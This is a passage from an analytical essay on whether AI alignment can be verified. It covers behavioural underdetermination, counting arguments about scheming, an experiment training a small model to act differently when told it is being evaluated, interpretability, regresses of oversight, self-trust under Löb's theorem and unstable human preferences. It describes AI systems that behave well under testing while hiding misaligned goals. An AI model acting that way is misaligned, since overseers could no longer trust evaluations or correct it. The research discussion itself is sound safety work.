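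The problem extends beyond AI, and philosophers still disagree about how to solve it. Swoyer (2003), in *Supplement to Relativism*, describes underdetermination as a general problem for inductive inference, from a child learning a first language to microphysics, and concludes that we need some way to restrict the hypotheses we consider. Titelbaum's *Not Enough There There* generalises the riddle to any process for detecting which hypothesis a body of evidence favours. Arvan is therefore right at least that observations alone never pick out one hypothesis.

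### What happens to the odds

Bayes' theorem shows exactly how much the tests can achieve. For an honest assistant and a "dated liar", which is honest until some date next year, it gives:

P(honest | results) / P(dated liar | results) = [P(honest) / P(dated liar)] × [P(results | honest) / P(results | dated liar)]

Both assistants would pass every test held this year, so the last fraction is 1. The odds between them therefore stay the same, however many tests the family runs.

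But the family can still learn a lot. Suppose they start 50% confident that the assistant is honest, 49% that it lies at random in one answer out of a hundred, and 1% that it is a dated liar. The assistant then gives 1,000 truthful answers. A random liar would do this only about once in 23,000 attempts, so the family can practically rule it out. The probability of honesty rises from 50% to about 98%, and that of a dated liar from 1% to about 2%. The odds between these two remain fifty to one.

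How far the family should trust the assistant therefore depends on their prior, the probabilities they started with. Arvan's journal article concludes that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, because infinitely more misaligned functions fit the evidence. That doesn't follow, because infinitely many possibilities can have a small total probability. If the assistant has a 0.5% probability of being a liar that switches tomorrow, a 0.25% probability of being one that switches the day after, and so on, halving each day, the probability that it is any of these infinitely many liars is 1%. The liars also couldn't all be equally probable, because infinitely many equal probabilities add up to either zero or infinity.

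For a trained network, the prior should reflect the learning method's inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some of the functions that fit the data over others. If developers repeated the same training ten thousand times from different random starting points and got a dated liar only once, the family would have good reason, without testing their own assistant, to favour the hypothesis that it is honest. The key premise of Arvan's argument is therefore that behavioural evidence is the only evidence and no prior is justified. Without that premise, 5 does not follow, even if the first three premises are true.

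### Bridges, medicines and nannies

If the argument applied without restriction, nobody could trust a bridge either. Every load test is consistent with the bridge holding until 1 January and then collapsing, and every drug trial is consistent with the drug working only until the trial ends. Arvan's own recommendation to police and deter AI would face the same problem, since deterrence that has always worked could stop working on any date. Engineers reject the possibility of a January collapse because they know how steel behaves, and nothing in that behavior depends on the date.

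However, an AI system differs from a bridge in two ways that make the worry more serious. It can contain something that responds to the date, or to signs that nobody is watching. It also has a reason to pass its developers' tests if it has a goal they would remove. Scientific American's article likewise points out that hiding a misaligned goal is a good strategy for achieving it, and that language models sometimes recognise tests and hide their abilities. "Behave well while they can still correct you" is also a much more natural rule than "be grue". People follow it, and Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to do the same, with software that reduced emissions when it detected a laboratory test.

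Parents face the same problem with a nanny who may behave well only when they are at home, but people understand each other much better than they understand what training does to a neural network. The strategic version of Arvan's argument is therefore a good reason to worry, though how much depends on how often training produces systems that behave well only when tested.

### Can counting supply the prior?

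One way to estimate which kind of goal a system has learned is to count the possible goals of each kind. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith calls an AI a "schemer" if it behaves well during training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith's report on scheming includes the argument that a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any goal, since pretending to be good serves nearly all of them. By this argument, there are "more" possible schemers, so we should expect training to produce one.

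Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never do well on examples they were not trained on. They consider a network trained on 992 sums of two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible sums and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that get all 992 right has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions get nearly every other sum wrong, but real networks learn to add.

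Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data, and that ordinary training avoided them. Ordinary training produced a network that fitted its training data perfectly and scored 98.5% on new data. The researchers then looked for bad networks by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of examples. They found many that fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Some of these had parameter values similar to those of the good network.

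A score of 98.5% on new data is strong evidence against treating every function that fits the training data as equally likely. It is much weaker evidence against scheming, because a schemer trying to pass would get the same score.

Carlsmith made a similar point in the discussion of the essay. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we don't know his tastes, we can reasonably think he probably ate Chinese food. If we then learn that he also went golfing, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, we learn little about what he eats. Likewise, the fact that training avoids networks that fail to generalise is evidence against schemers only if it selects the others for a trait that schemers lack. Carlsmith conceded that the counting argument isn't very rigorous, and that real evidence about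 what training selects for could quickly outweigh it.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, objected that Belrose and Pope should count the ways to implement a function instead of the functions themselves. Suppose a program has 100 bits. If a table of memorised answers takes 90 bits, the other 10 can be set in about a thousand ways. If a general rule for addition takes only 20 bits, the other 80 can be set in about 10^24 ways. Counting programs therefore correctly predicts that networks will generalise.

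Steven Byrnes argued in the same discussion that this kind of count may still favour misaligned goals, because a program needs more bits to specify helpfulness than to pick up whatever goal happens to be in its memory. He added that deception requires more computation than honesty, which counts against deception. One of the essay's authors saw no reason why reasoning about 100-bit programs should carry over to neural networks. Hubinger agreed that there was no airtight mathematical argument that deception is likely in neural networks.

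Counting gives unstable answers because the probability that a "random" AI goal has some property is undefined until someone specifies how the goal is chosen. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

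A commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of choosing goals. The post's author replied that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution readily produces legs. The result depends on how selection works, and nobody knows how hard it is to set up a selection process that reliably produces AI that doesn't kill people. The author accepts that counting possible goals provides some evidence, but that this evidence is weaker the further the counting method is from how developers actually train systems.

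### Is there a goal to discover?

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a system has a precise hidden goal at all. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. In a pond where nearly all the black dots are flies, evolution could not have selected for one aim over the other. Belrose and Pope answer that there is no exact fact about the frog's aim. They argue that evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to encounter, and that such systems are aligned in every sense that matters.

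This works well for the household assistant as long as its future resembles its training. But if the assistant later controls the family's bank accounts, it may encounter situations that its training never covered. Which goal it learned then matters a great deal, whatever one thinks a goal really is.

### A model that switches on cue

Belrose and Pope think the inductive bias of neural networks makes scheming unlikely, and put its probability at perhaps 0.1%. One reason they give is that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly. A schemer, by contrast, must change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it can get away with something. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, set out to show that an ordinary language model can learn to switch behaviour in this way.

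Santos-Grueiro calls two hypotheses about a system "normatively indistinguishable" if they predict exactly the same observations, with the same probabilities, in a given set of tests. His theorem has three assumptions: the evaluator sees only a finite set of interactions, the system can respond to signals correlated with being evaluated, and two hypotheses match in the tests but differ elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test of that kind can tell the two hypotheses apart. The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Agarwal's theorem on finite observation has much the same form, but Santos-Grueiro adds systems that react to the test itself.

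In a simulation that illustrates the danger, an agent has to cross a ten-by-ten grid without stepping in lava. Blue guardrails always surround the safe bridge in the tests, but in deployment they appear only half the time. One agent always tries to avoid the lava. The other does so only when it detects a high density of guardrails, and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 runs, they failed about equally often in the tests (0.009% and 0.008%), but in deployment the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. Santos-Grueiro programmed both behaviors, so the result doesn't show how often training produces the second kind of agent. A tester who removed the guardrails from a few layouts would also have caught the second agent immediately.

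For the main demonstration, Santos-Grueiro used about 1,500 examples to train a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to output "refuse" when its instructions stated that it was under evaluation and "comply" when they stated that it was in deployment. On new requests, it chose the right label every time. But when Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions, it produced the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and only one of those was a "comply". The model had apparently learned to react to particular phrases rather than to recognise tests robustly.

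Santos-Grueiro concludes that inductive bias doesn't rule out such behaviour in practice. The experiment does show that the behaviour is easy to train on purpose. But every training example rewarded the switch, just as Goldstein and colleagues deliberately rewarded mistakes. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about Belrose and Pope's claim, which is about whether switching would arise when nobody trains for it.

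The paper's most useful result for testers is a limit on how much a system's behaviour can differ between tests and real use. If V is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of actions, and I is the information that the system's observations carry about which setting it is in, then V ≤ √(2I). A system that can't tell a test from real use must therefore act with the same probabilities in both. If tests and real use are equally common and the system's best possible guess about which it is facing is right 55% of the time, the probability of any given action can differ by at most ten percentage points. Making tests more realistic therefore helps even when adding more of them doesn't. But this is hard to do for Arvan's example, because it is difficult to build a convincing test in which an AI has really gained power over humanity.

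### Looking inside

Two systems that give the same answers may compute them differently. A system that lies only outside tests has to work out whether it is being tested, even during a test. Santos-Grueiro therefore proposes recording the network's internal activity along with its answers. If this activity differs systematically between an honest system and one that lies only outside tests, an evaluator can in principle tell them apart even when their answers are identical.

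The last fraction in the Bayesian formula is then no longer 1. Suppose that a detector finds an "Is this a test?" computation influencing the answers in 90% of dated liars but only 10% of honest systems. If it finds nothing in the family's assistant, the odds of honesty rise from 50:1 to 450:1. These numbers are invented, and real ones are difficult to get because an honest system may also notice that it is being tested.

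In *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, should be part of how developers design aligned systems. They prefer methods that intervene on the network, such as activation patching, which copies part of its internal activity from one run into another to see whether the output changes. They argue that methods that only correlate inputs with outputs can't reveal the causes of deceptive reasoning as these interventions can.

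Arvan replies that internal evidence also comes from a tiny fraction of all possible situations. This is true of recorded activity, but a network has a finite number of parameters, and developers can read every one. If a finished network is going to lie on a certain date, something in those parameters, or in the input it receives by then, must cause it to. Interpreting the parameters is harder than reading them, because a component that looks like "honesty" might mean "honesty until 2030", a worry related to the philosopher Saul Kripke's paradox about following rules. On practical grounds, the forum post *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* disputes the common view, which its author once shared, that interpretability offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. But even unreliable internal evidence can be useful if it tends to differ between honest and deceptive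 systems.

### Which experiments would help?

If Arvan's argument succeeds only in part, developers should put less effort into adding similar tests and more into finding out which functions training favours. They could train many copies of a model from different starting points and measure how often conditional behaviour appears without anyone intending it. They could also track that behaviour during training to see what makes it appear or disappear. Santos-Grueiro's switching model suggests a further experiment, in which one team trains models to misbehave when given a cue, and a second team that doesn't know the cue tries to identify those models from their internal activity.

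New tests are still useful when the competing hypotheses predict different results. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay described an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an AI agent was trained on video game levels that always had a coin at the right-hand edge. The agent learned to run to the right instead of to collect the coin. Thousands more such levels would not have revealed the mistake, but a level with the coin somewhere else would. Moving the coin in about 2% of the training levels was enough to fix it.

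## Do rules and overseers need further rules and overseers without end?

Moving the coin was an easy fix because everybody could see that running past it was a mistake. It is harder to say what counts as a mistake in keeping a family safe, and any rule a developer writes to explain it may need explaining too. Whoever watches the assistant may also need watching. A series like this, in which each step needs another of the same kind, is a regress. Some critics conclude that alignment work can never end.

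### When is a regress vicious?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* gives the example of a borrowed bag of sugar. Anne gets it from Breanna, who had to borrow it from Craig, who had to borrow it from Devi, and so on. If the chain ends, the last person supplied the sugar, but if it never ends, nothing explains how Anne could have any. This regress is vicious because each step depends on the next, so nothing is settled unless the series ends. The natural numbers also go on for ever, since each has a successor, but that regress is harmless because the number 3 doesn't depend on the number 4.

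A journal article also called *Infinite Regress Arguments* distinguishes regress arguments that show a proposed solution never solves its problem from those that refute a general claim. For example, if "every rule needs another rule" implied that nobody can follow any rule, that claim would be false, because people do follow rules.

### Rules for applying rules

Seo and Thorson, in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, retell a story by the playwright Jean Kerr. Before a dinner party, Kerr told her three boys not to go into the living room, use the guest towels or leave their bicycles on the front steps. The boys ate the daisies on the dining table. Kerr could have added a rule against eating the decorations, but then somebody would have had to decide whether a bowl of fruit counted as a decoration.

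The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. Saul Kripke turned this into a puzzle in 1982, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out. Someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" this person has always meant "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. The correct answer would then be 5. All the person's earlier sums fit both meanings. Citing a more general rule, such as "put the two heaps together and count them", doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" too.

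Arvan's argument was about what observers can learn from limited evidence, but Kripke's sceptic grants that the person knows everything about their own past behaviour and state of mind, and asks which of those facts makes it true that they meant addition. One answer is that they were disposed to say 125. Kripke replies that nobody is disposed to add numbers too large for them to handle, and that a disposition concerns what people will say, not what they ought to say.

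A computer doesn't need a second rule to tell it how to apply the first, because its circuits produce an output without one. The regress therefore can't stop an assistant from acting, or from acting well. It is a problem for the assistant's makers, who want to write down which actions would be right.

Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, argue that this difficulty affects every attempt to build morality into machines. A clever machine may find a valid reading of its instructions that people disapprove of. Their best example is from American football, where players invented the "flying wedge", in which the whole team linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. No rule prohibited it, but the sport outlawed it because it was dangerous and dull and left little room for skill, which the rules never mentioned. A rule such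 as "always interpret the rules artistically" would have needed interpreting too. People may not have known how much they valued skilful play until the wedge threatened it, in which case they could not have written that value down beforehand.

Badea and Artus conclude that nobody can program a perfectly moral agent in advance. They also propose a "law" that the danger grows with the machine's power to affect the world, which is a reason to start with machines that only give advice. They mainly recommend that developers "show, not tell" by giving a machine values to weigh, watching how it acts on them, and adjusting it until it displays a good character. Some of these values would depend on other people's opinions, such as being trusted rather than being honest. This makes success easier to measure, but an assistant that hides its mistakes may win more trust than one that admits them.

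The flying wedge is good evidence that no list of rules guarantees good behaviour. It is weaker evidence about how often a machine will choose a bad reading, because bad readings, like Arvan's misaligned functions, may be improbable even if there are endlessly many of them. Football's rule-makers could also ban the wedge after seeing it, but a family can't undo a fatal mistake.

### Does shared practice stop the regress?

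Kripke's own answer appeals to the community. He accepts that no fact about a person makes it true that they mean addition. But people can still reasonably say that someone means addition if that person's answers agree closely enough with everyone else's. Kripke is describing when people accept one another as adding. He doesn't claim that the community's habits make 125 the right answer, so he can avoid the objection that the community has also done only finitely many sums and perhaps everybody means quaddition.

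Another reply is that understanding a rule usually involves no interpretation. Wittgenstein held that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that their grasp shows in how they follow it from case to case. Lawyers have the same dispute. Wieczorkowski, in *An Expressivist Response to the Infinite Regress of Interpretation Argument*, describes Stanley Fish's objection that people can argue about what "taking" is in a rule against taking someone's property without consent, and can argue in similar ways about rules for interpreting the law. Andrei Marmor responds that people must understand a text before they can interpret it, so interpretation is the exception. Wieczorkowski thinks that the law always needs interpreting, but that the regress stops at what legal experts mean by their rules, which needs no deeper justification.

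Either reply defeats the key premise that applying a rule always requires another rule. But both replies depend on people agreeing in practice, and Seo and Thorson point out that for ethics there may be no agreed community to judge whether someone is following a rule properly. Almost everyone agrees on the answer to 68 + 57, but parents disagree about whether an assistant should read a teenager's messages. Choosing a fair procedure for settling such disagreements is a separate problem.

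Wittgenstein's point can also guide training. If people learn a rule by seeing others follow it, developers could show a machine how people with different backgrounds carry out the same request in many settings. The developers could then tell the machine only whether its own attempts were satisfactory, because it would have to interpret a written explanation too.

Training on human feedback looks a lot like this, especially since it follows pretraining on a vast record of people using words with one another. However, a child learning what "be careful with the baby" means can ask questions, give reasons and be corrected for years, while a rater typically compares two answers and moves on. Children also share most of their natural reactions with their teachers, which helps them continue in the same way in new cases, whereas a network continues according to its inductive bias. Feedback is therefore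 at best a partial introduction to a practice, and whether it is enough depends on how the system handles cases it was never shown.

### Who checks the checker?

"Scalable oversight" methods let people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. Gumbau Mezquita argues that these methods require an endless series of supervisors. A second AI checks the family's assistant, a third checks the second, and so on. If a supervisor is weaker than the system below it, it can inspect only part of what that system does, and the system could change for the worse in the part it misses. A supervisor that can represent everything the system might do must be equally expressive, which in Gumbau Mezquita's view makes it a general AI too. No algorithm can then certify that it will keep supervising correctly as it modifies itself. Adding another supervisor creates the same problem one level up, so the top system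 is always uncertified.

The regress is vicious if an unconditional certificate is required, because each certificate depends on the next. But the argument doesn't justify the step from "equally expressive" to "general AI". Equal expressiveness here requires only Turing-completeness, which quite simple programming languages have. The theorem also assumes that every supervisor modifies itself, and developers can build one that doesn't. As in proof-carrying code, a small, fixed program can check a proof about a system far more capable than itself.

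The case against weak supervisors also has a gap, since it assumes that they choose in advance what to inspect. A parent who couldn't do an assistant's job but checks 300 of its receipts at random will probably catch it if it falsifies one in a hundred. Random checks are much less useful against a single disastrous act.

It is also possible to calculate how much risk a tall tower adds. If the family needs every level to do its job, the probability that at least one fails is no greater than the sum of their individual probabilities of failure:

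P(at least one failure) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …

With a 1% chance of failure at each level, this bound is 10% for ten levels and 100% for a hundred, which makes it useless. If the levels fail independently, the actual probability that at least one of a hundred fails is about 63%, and it approaches certainty as levels are added. But if the first level has a 1% chance of failure, the second 0.5%, the third 0.25% and so on, the total risk is at most 2%, even if the series of levels is endless.

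But the probabilities will halve only if each check is easier, or more reliable for some other reason, than the one below it. Debate, a proposal that Gumbau Mezquita criticises, is meant to achieve this by having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. If they disagree about the family's tax return, they may be able to narrow the dispute to one receipt, which a parent can read.

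The key premise of the oversight regress is that checking work is as hard as doing it. This is false for a sudoku, which may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. It may be true for a child's medical treatment plan, because judging the plan could take nearly as much knowledge as making it. Finding a flaw that somebody has hidden in a program may even be harder than writing the program.

### Can a reasoner trust itself?

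An assistant that replaces itself with a better version has to decide whether to trust the replacement. If it reasons by formal proof, two theorems in logic stand in its way. They concern consistent systems of axioms and proof rules that are strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms an algorithm can list. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that no such system can prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem is more general. For any statement S, if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can already prove S. ("Provable" here means provable in that same system.) The proof is short:

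1. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S is true".
2. If L is provable, the system can prove "if L is provable, then S is true". It can also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof. It can therefore prove S.
3. By assumption, if S is provable, then S is true. So if L is provable, S is true.
4. Step 3 has proved L itself, so L is provable, and S follows.

A consistent system can't prove "0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it therefore can't prove "if this system proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" either. In general, it can prove "if this system proves S, then S" only when it can already prove S, so it can't prove that it is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true.

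In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied what this means for an AI that builds its successor. The household assistant, for example, might act only after proving an action safe, and might be considering a faster version of itself with the same policy. It can't predict everything the faster version will do, so it has to reason in general terms that the new version will open the door only after proving that this is safe, that whatever the new version proves is true, and that opening the door will therefore be safe. The second step holds only if the proof system that both versions use is sound, which the assistant can't prove. It could approve a successor with a weaker proof system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

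The problem has several partial solutions. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff themselves constructed two endless sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. The same paper suggests letting the second agent think but not act, so that the first only has to trust its judgement about particular actions. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Too much trust would also be a problem, because if every version of the assistant could prove that its successor would repair the smoke alarm, each might leave the job to the next, and the alarm would never get repaired.

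Another option is to weaken the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about self-referential sentences, and offers two weaker logics that avoid this.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) replace proof with probability, building on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They define an agent as trusting its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they choose whichever response they expect would have been best to commit to beforehand. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify its later self, even though it knows how that self will choose but not what it will choose.

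The assumptions are strong. Each modification may change only one response and can't trigger further modifications. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice, or else overestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They describe their results as sketches and think a realistic version needs a theory of how to reason with limited computing power. Their starting point for such a theory is logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements so that nobody can easily make money by betting against them.

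Even a complete theory would guarantee only that an agent's goals persist. An assistant that cares only about the electricity bill could trust its successors to care only about that too.

The self-trust regress works as an argument against alignment only if nobody should trust a reasoner that can't prove its own soundness. No human meets that standard. Developers don't ask a language model to prove its successor sound either, and they can judge new versions by their performance. A separate checker with a stronger proof system could prove the assistant's system sound, although it couldn't prove its own system sound.

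### Where research could stop the series

The best response to the problem of endless rules is to put less effort into adding rules and more into judging cases together. Researchers could give a system and several groups of people the same unfamiliar household dilemmas and measure whether the system agrees with people as often as people agree with one another. Developers could keep the decided cases as precedents, as courts do, and continue correcting the system after families start to use it.

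Oversight researchers should find out which tasks are easier to check than to do. They could plant known errors in an assistant's work and measure how many of them weaker checkers miss, then do the same for the checkers' reports. If the failure rate doesn't fall from one level to the next, adding more levels of checkers may help little. Developers can also make work easier to check, for example by requiring the assistant to attach a receipt to every line of the tax return.

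For self-trust, the alternative to proof is to give a new version limited powers at first. It could advise while the old version keeps acting, and gain permissions as its record improves. The family should be able to return to the old version at any time, so the code that allows this has to be among the parts that no version may rewrite.

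## Does a single person have values coherent enough to align with?

A family must know what it wants from its assistant to judge whether a new version is an improvement. Family members disagree, so the simplest case is an assistant that serves only the father. Critics claim that his preferences contradict each other, that he constructs them when somebody asks, that nobody can infer them from what he does, and that they change. These four problems are easy to confuse, but they are separate. His preferences could contradict each other even if he has lasting underlying values, and they could be consistent on any one day but change over the years.

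### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

If a person has a single ranking of what he values, asking which of two things he would rather have should put them in the same order as asking how much each is worth to him. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs were almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94.

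In the first experiment, 173 students said which bet they would rather play in each of six such pairs. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They had chosen the safer bet about half the time, but 127 of them (73%) priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. These bets were imaginary, so Lichtenstein and Slovic also had 14 students play for real money, after careful instructions and three rounds of each question. Eleven of them still reversed their preferences at least once. Lichtenstein and Slovic report the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

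Someone with these preferences can lose money repeatedly. One student Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed chose the safer bet all three times, but in the final round he valued it at 400 points and the riskier one at 550. He should therefore be willing to buy the riskier bet for 550 points, swap it for the safer one, and sell that for 400. He would then have no bet and 150 fewer points, and the trading could start again. An assistant that satisfied each of the father's preferences as he expressed it could empty his bank account in the same way.

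### Noisy choices or no values?

The father could have a stable ranking and report it carelessly. Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether random slips could explain their results. In the first experiment, students chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1%. Random slips in reporting a single ranking could not produce such a lopsided result, however often they occurred. The students weren't indifferent between the bets either, since they described their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later reversed them.

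The likely explanation is that people price bets and choose between them in different ways. To set a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not by enough. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point. In a second experiment with 49 pairs, the size of the possible losses affected only choices, and the size of the possible winnings affected only prices.

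So choices are a sign of what people value, but the errors are systematic, and we can't tell from the experiment whether the choice or the price is more accurate. The experiment doesn't show that people have no values, and nothing in the results suggests that anyone would rather lose money than win it. The bets in each pair had nearly equal average payoffs, so a small difference in method could change which bet a person favored.

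*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values and reasons. In this model, people judge each option by several values, weigh those judgements against each other if they can, and then decide. If the father has to choose a care home for his mother, he may care about her safety and independence as much as he always has, but his preference between two homes is new and may depend on which value the brochure brings to mind.

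Sometimes weighing values against each other doesn't produce a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democracy where one risks severe poverty and a materially secure country without political freedom. Someone may prefer neither without finding them equally good. If they were exactly equal, adding ten dollars to one option would make it preferable, but it plainly wouldn't. So even if the father has values, they may not give a complete ranking of his options.

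People also waver over moral questions. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the cases in every session. On average, participants changed their answer to the same case 6–20% of the time, and more often when some considerations favored one patient and some the other. Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that the choices alone can't show whether these participants were getting tired or had worked out what mattered to them. An AI should learn from their earlier answers in the first case and their later ones in the second.

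### What does the smoker want?

The assistant can't work out what the father wants just by watching what he does, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and contains all the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both.

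Suppose the father buys cigarettes whenever he passes the shop and declines nicotine patches whenever somebody offers them. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | What he wants | How he acts | What would help him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented smoker | Cigarettes and no patches | Picks what he wants most | Ordering cigarettes |
| Self-defeating quitter | Patches and no cigarettes | Picks what he wants least | Ordering patches |
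| Creature of habit | Nothing | Follows the fixed rule "buy cigarettes, decline patches" | Nothing in particular |

All three explanations predict the father's behaviour perfectly, so watching him for longer doesn't help. Asking him doesn't help either, because his answers are also behaviour, and a man who reliably defeats his own goals would misreport them. This is worse than Arvan's problem with testing AI systems, because these explanations agree in every possible situation, not only in the tested ones. The assistant can't avoid the risk by being cautious either, because whatever it does, some goal that fits the father's behaviour would make its shortfall at least half the greatest possible.

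Scientists often choose between hypotheses that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. A programmer can turn the contented smoker into the self-defeating quitter by reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner pick the lowest number instead of the highest. This takes very little extra code, so the two are about equally simple. The creature of habit is about as simple as any explanation can be, because the program only has to describe the behaviour, which every other explanation has to generate too. (These results assume a programming language in which such basic operations are short.)

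Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the true explanation of a person is more complicated than these. Suppose the father really wants to stop smoking but gives in after a bad day at work. A full explanation has to specify how bad the day must be and how much his resolve weakens, so someone who always preferred the simplest explanation would reject the correct one.

### Assumptions that break the tie

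An observer therefore has to assume something about how people make mistakes. AI systems that learn from people often assume that a person is more likely to choose an option the more he values it. For the father at the shop, the usual formula, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss, gives:

P(buys) / P(doesn't buy) = e^(β × D)

Here D is how much more he values buying than not buying, and β is how reliably he acts on his values. If he buys nine times out of ten, the ratio is 9, so β × D must be about 2.2. The data determine only this product, so they fit a man who likes smoking and usually acts on that (β = 1, D = 2.2) as well as one who wants to stop and usually does the opposite (β = −1, D = −2.2). Assuming that β is positive selects the first explanation. If he is really a would-be quitter who keeps relapsing, that is the wrong answer, because his frequent relapses are counted as a strong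 preference for cigarettes.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming instead that people use their limited time, memory and attention sensibly. The longer someone has thought about a decision, the better evidence it then is of what he wants. If the father buys cigarettes when he is exhausted but on a quiet Sunday signs up for a course to stop smoking, this assumption supports choosing the patches.

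Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative". People constantly make them about each other and often agree, so the theorem doesn't prevent the mother from knowing that her husband wants to quit. Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think she will probably win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think he has the better hand because he seems confident. Her calculation would be different in each case, but an observer who could see it would still have to know what each part of it stood for.

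The theorem therefore shows that values can't be learned from behaviour alone. They might still be learned from behaviour combined with assumptions about human error, but predicting the behaviour more accurately can't show that those assumptions are right.

### Earlier values or later ones?

Alignment gets harder if the assistant can change what the father wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine an AI that can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, an AI that adds up his ratings as he gives them does better by converting him if it has at least three rounds, because −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Carroll and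 colleagues argue that recommendation systems that maximise clicks over a long period have much the same objective.

Neither Bob's original values nor his later ones are a satisfactory standard for judging the AI, as another of their examples shows. Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to order fast food. If her later values count, the assistant may do best by soothing her worries until she is truly happy with a terrible diet. If her earlier values count, it has to keep refusing forever, even if she has recovered and thought carefully about what she now wants.

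Serving someone's earlier values can also make them miserable. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

The mathematics doesn't determine which version of a person an AI should align with. If we replace Bob's conspiracy theories with piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, the same numbers describe a change that many parents would approve of. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for an AI whose user's preferences can change. Every one either rewards some undesirable influence or makes the AI so cautious that it often does nothing.

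Großmann uses the term "performative target shift" for when AI systems change the preferences and values by which people later judge them. For example, widespread use of AI might make people more willing to let machines act on their own. A system could then be misaligned at launch and aligned ten years later without having changed.

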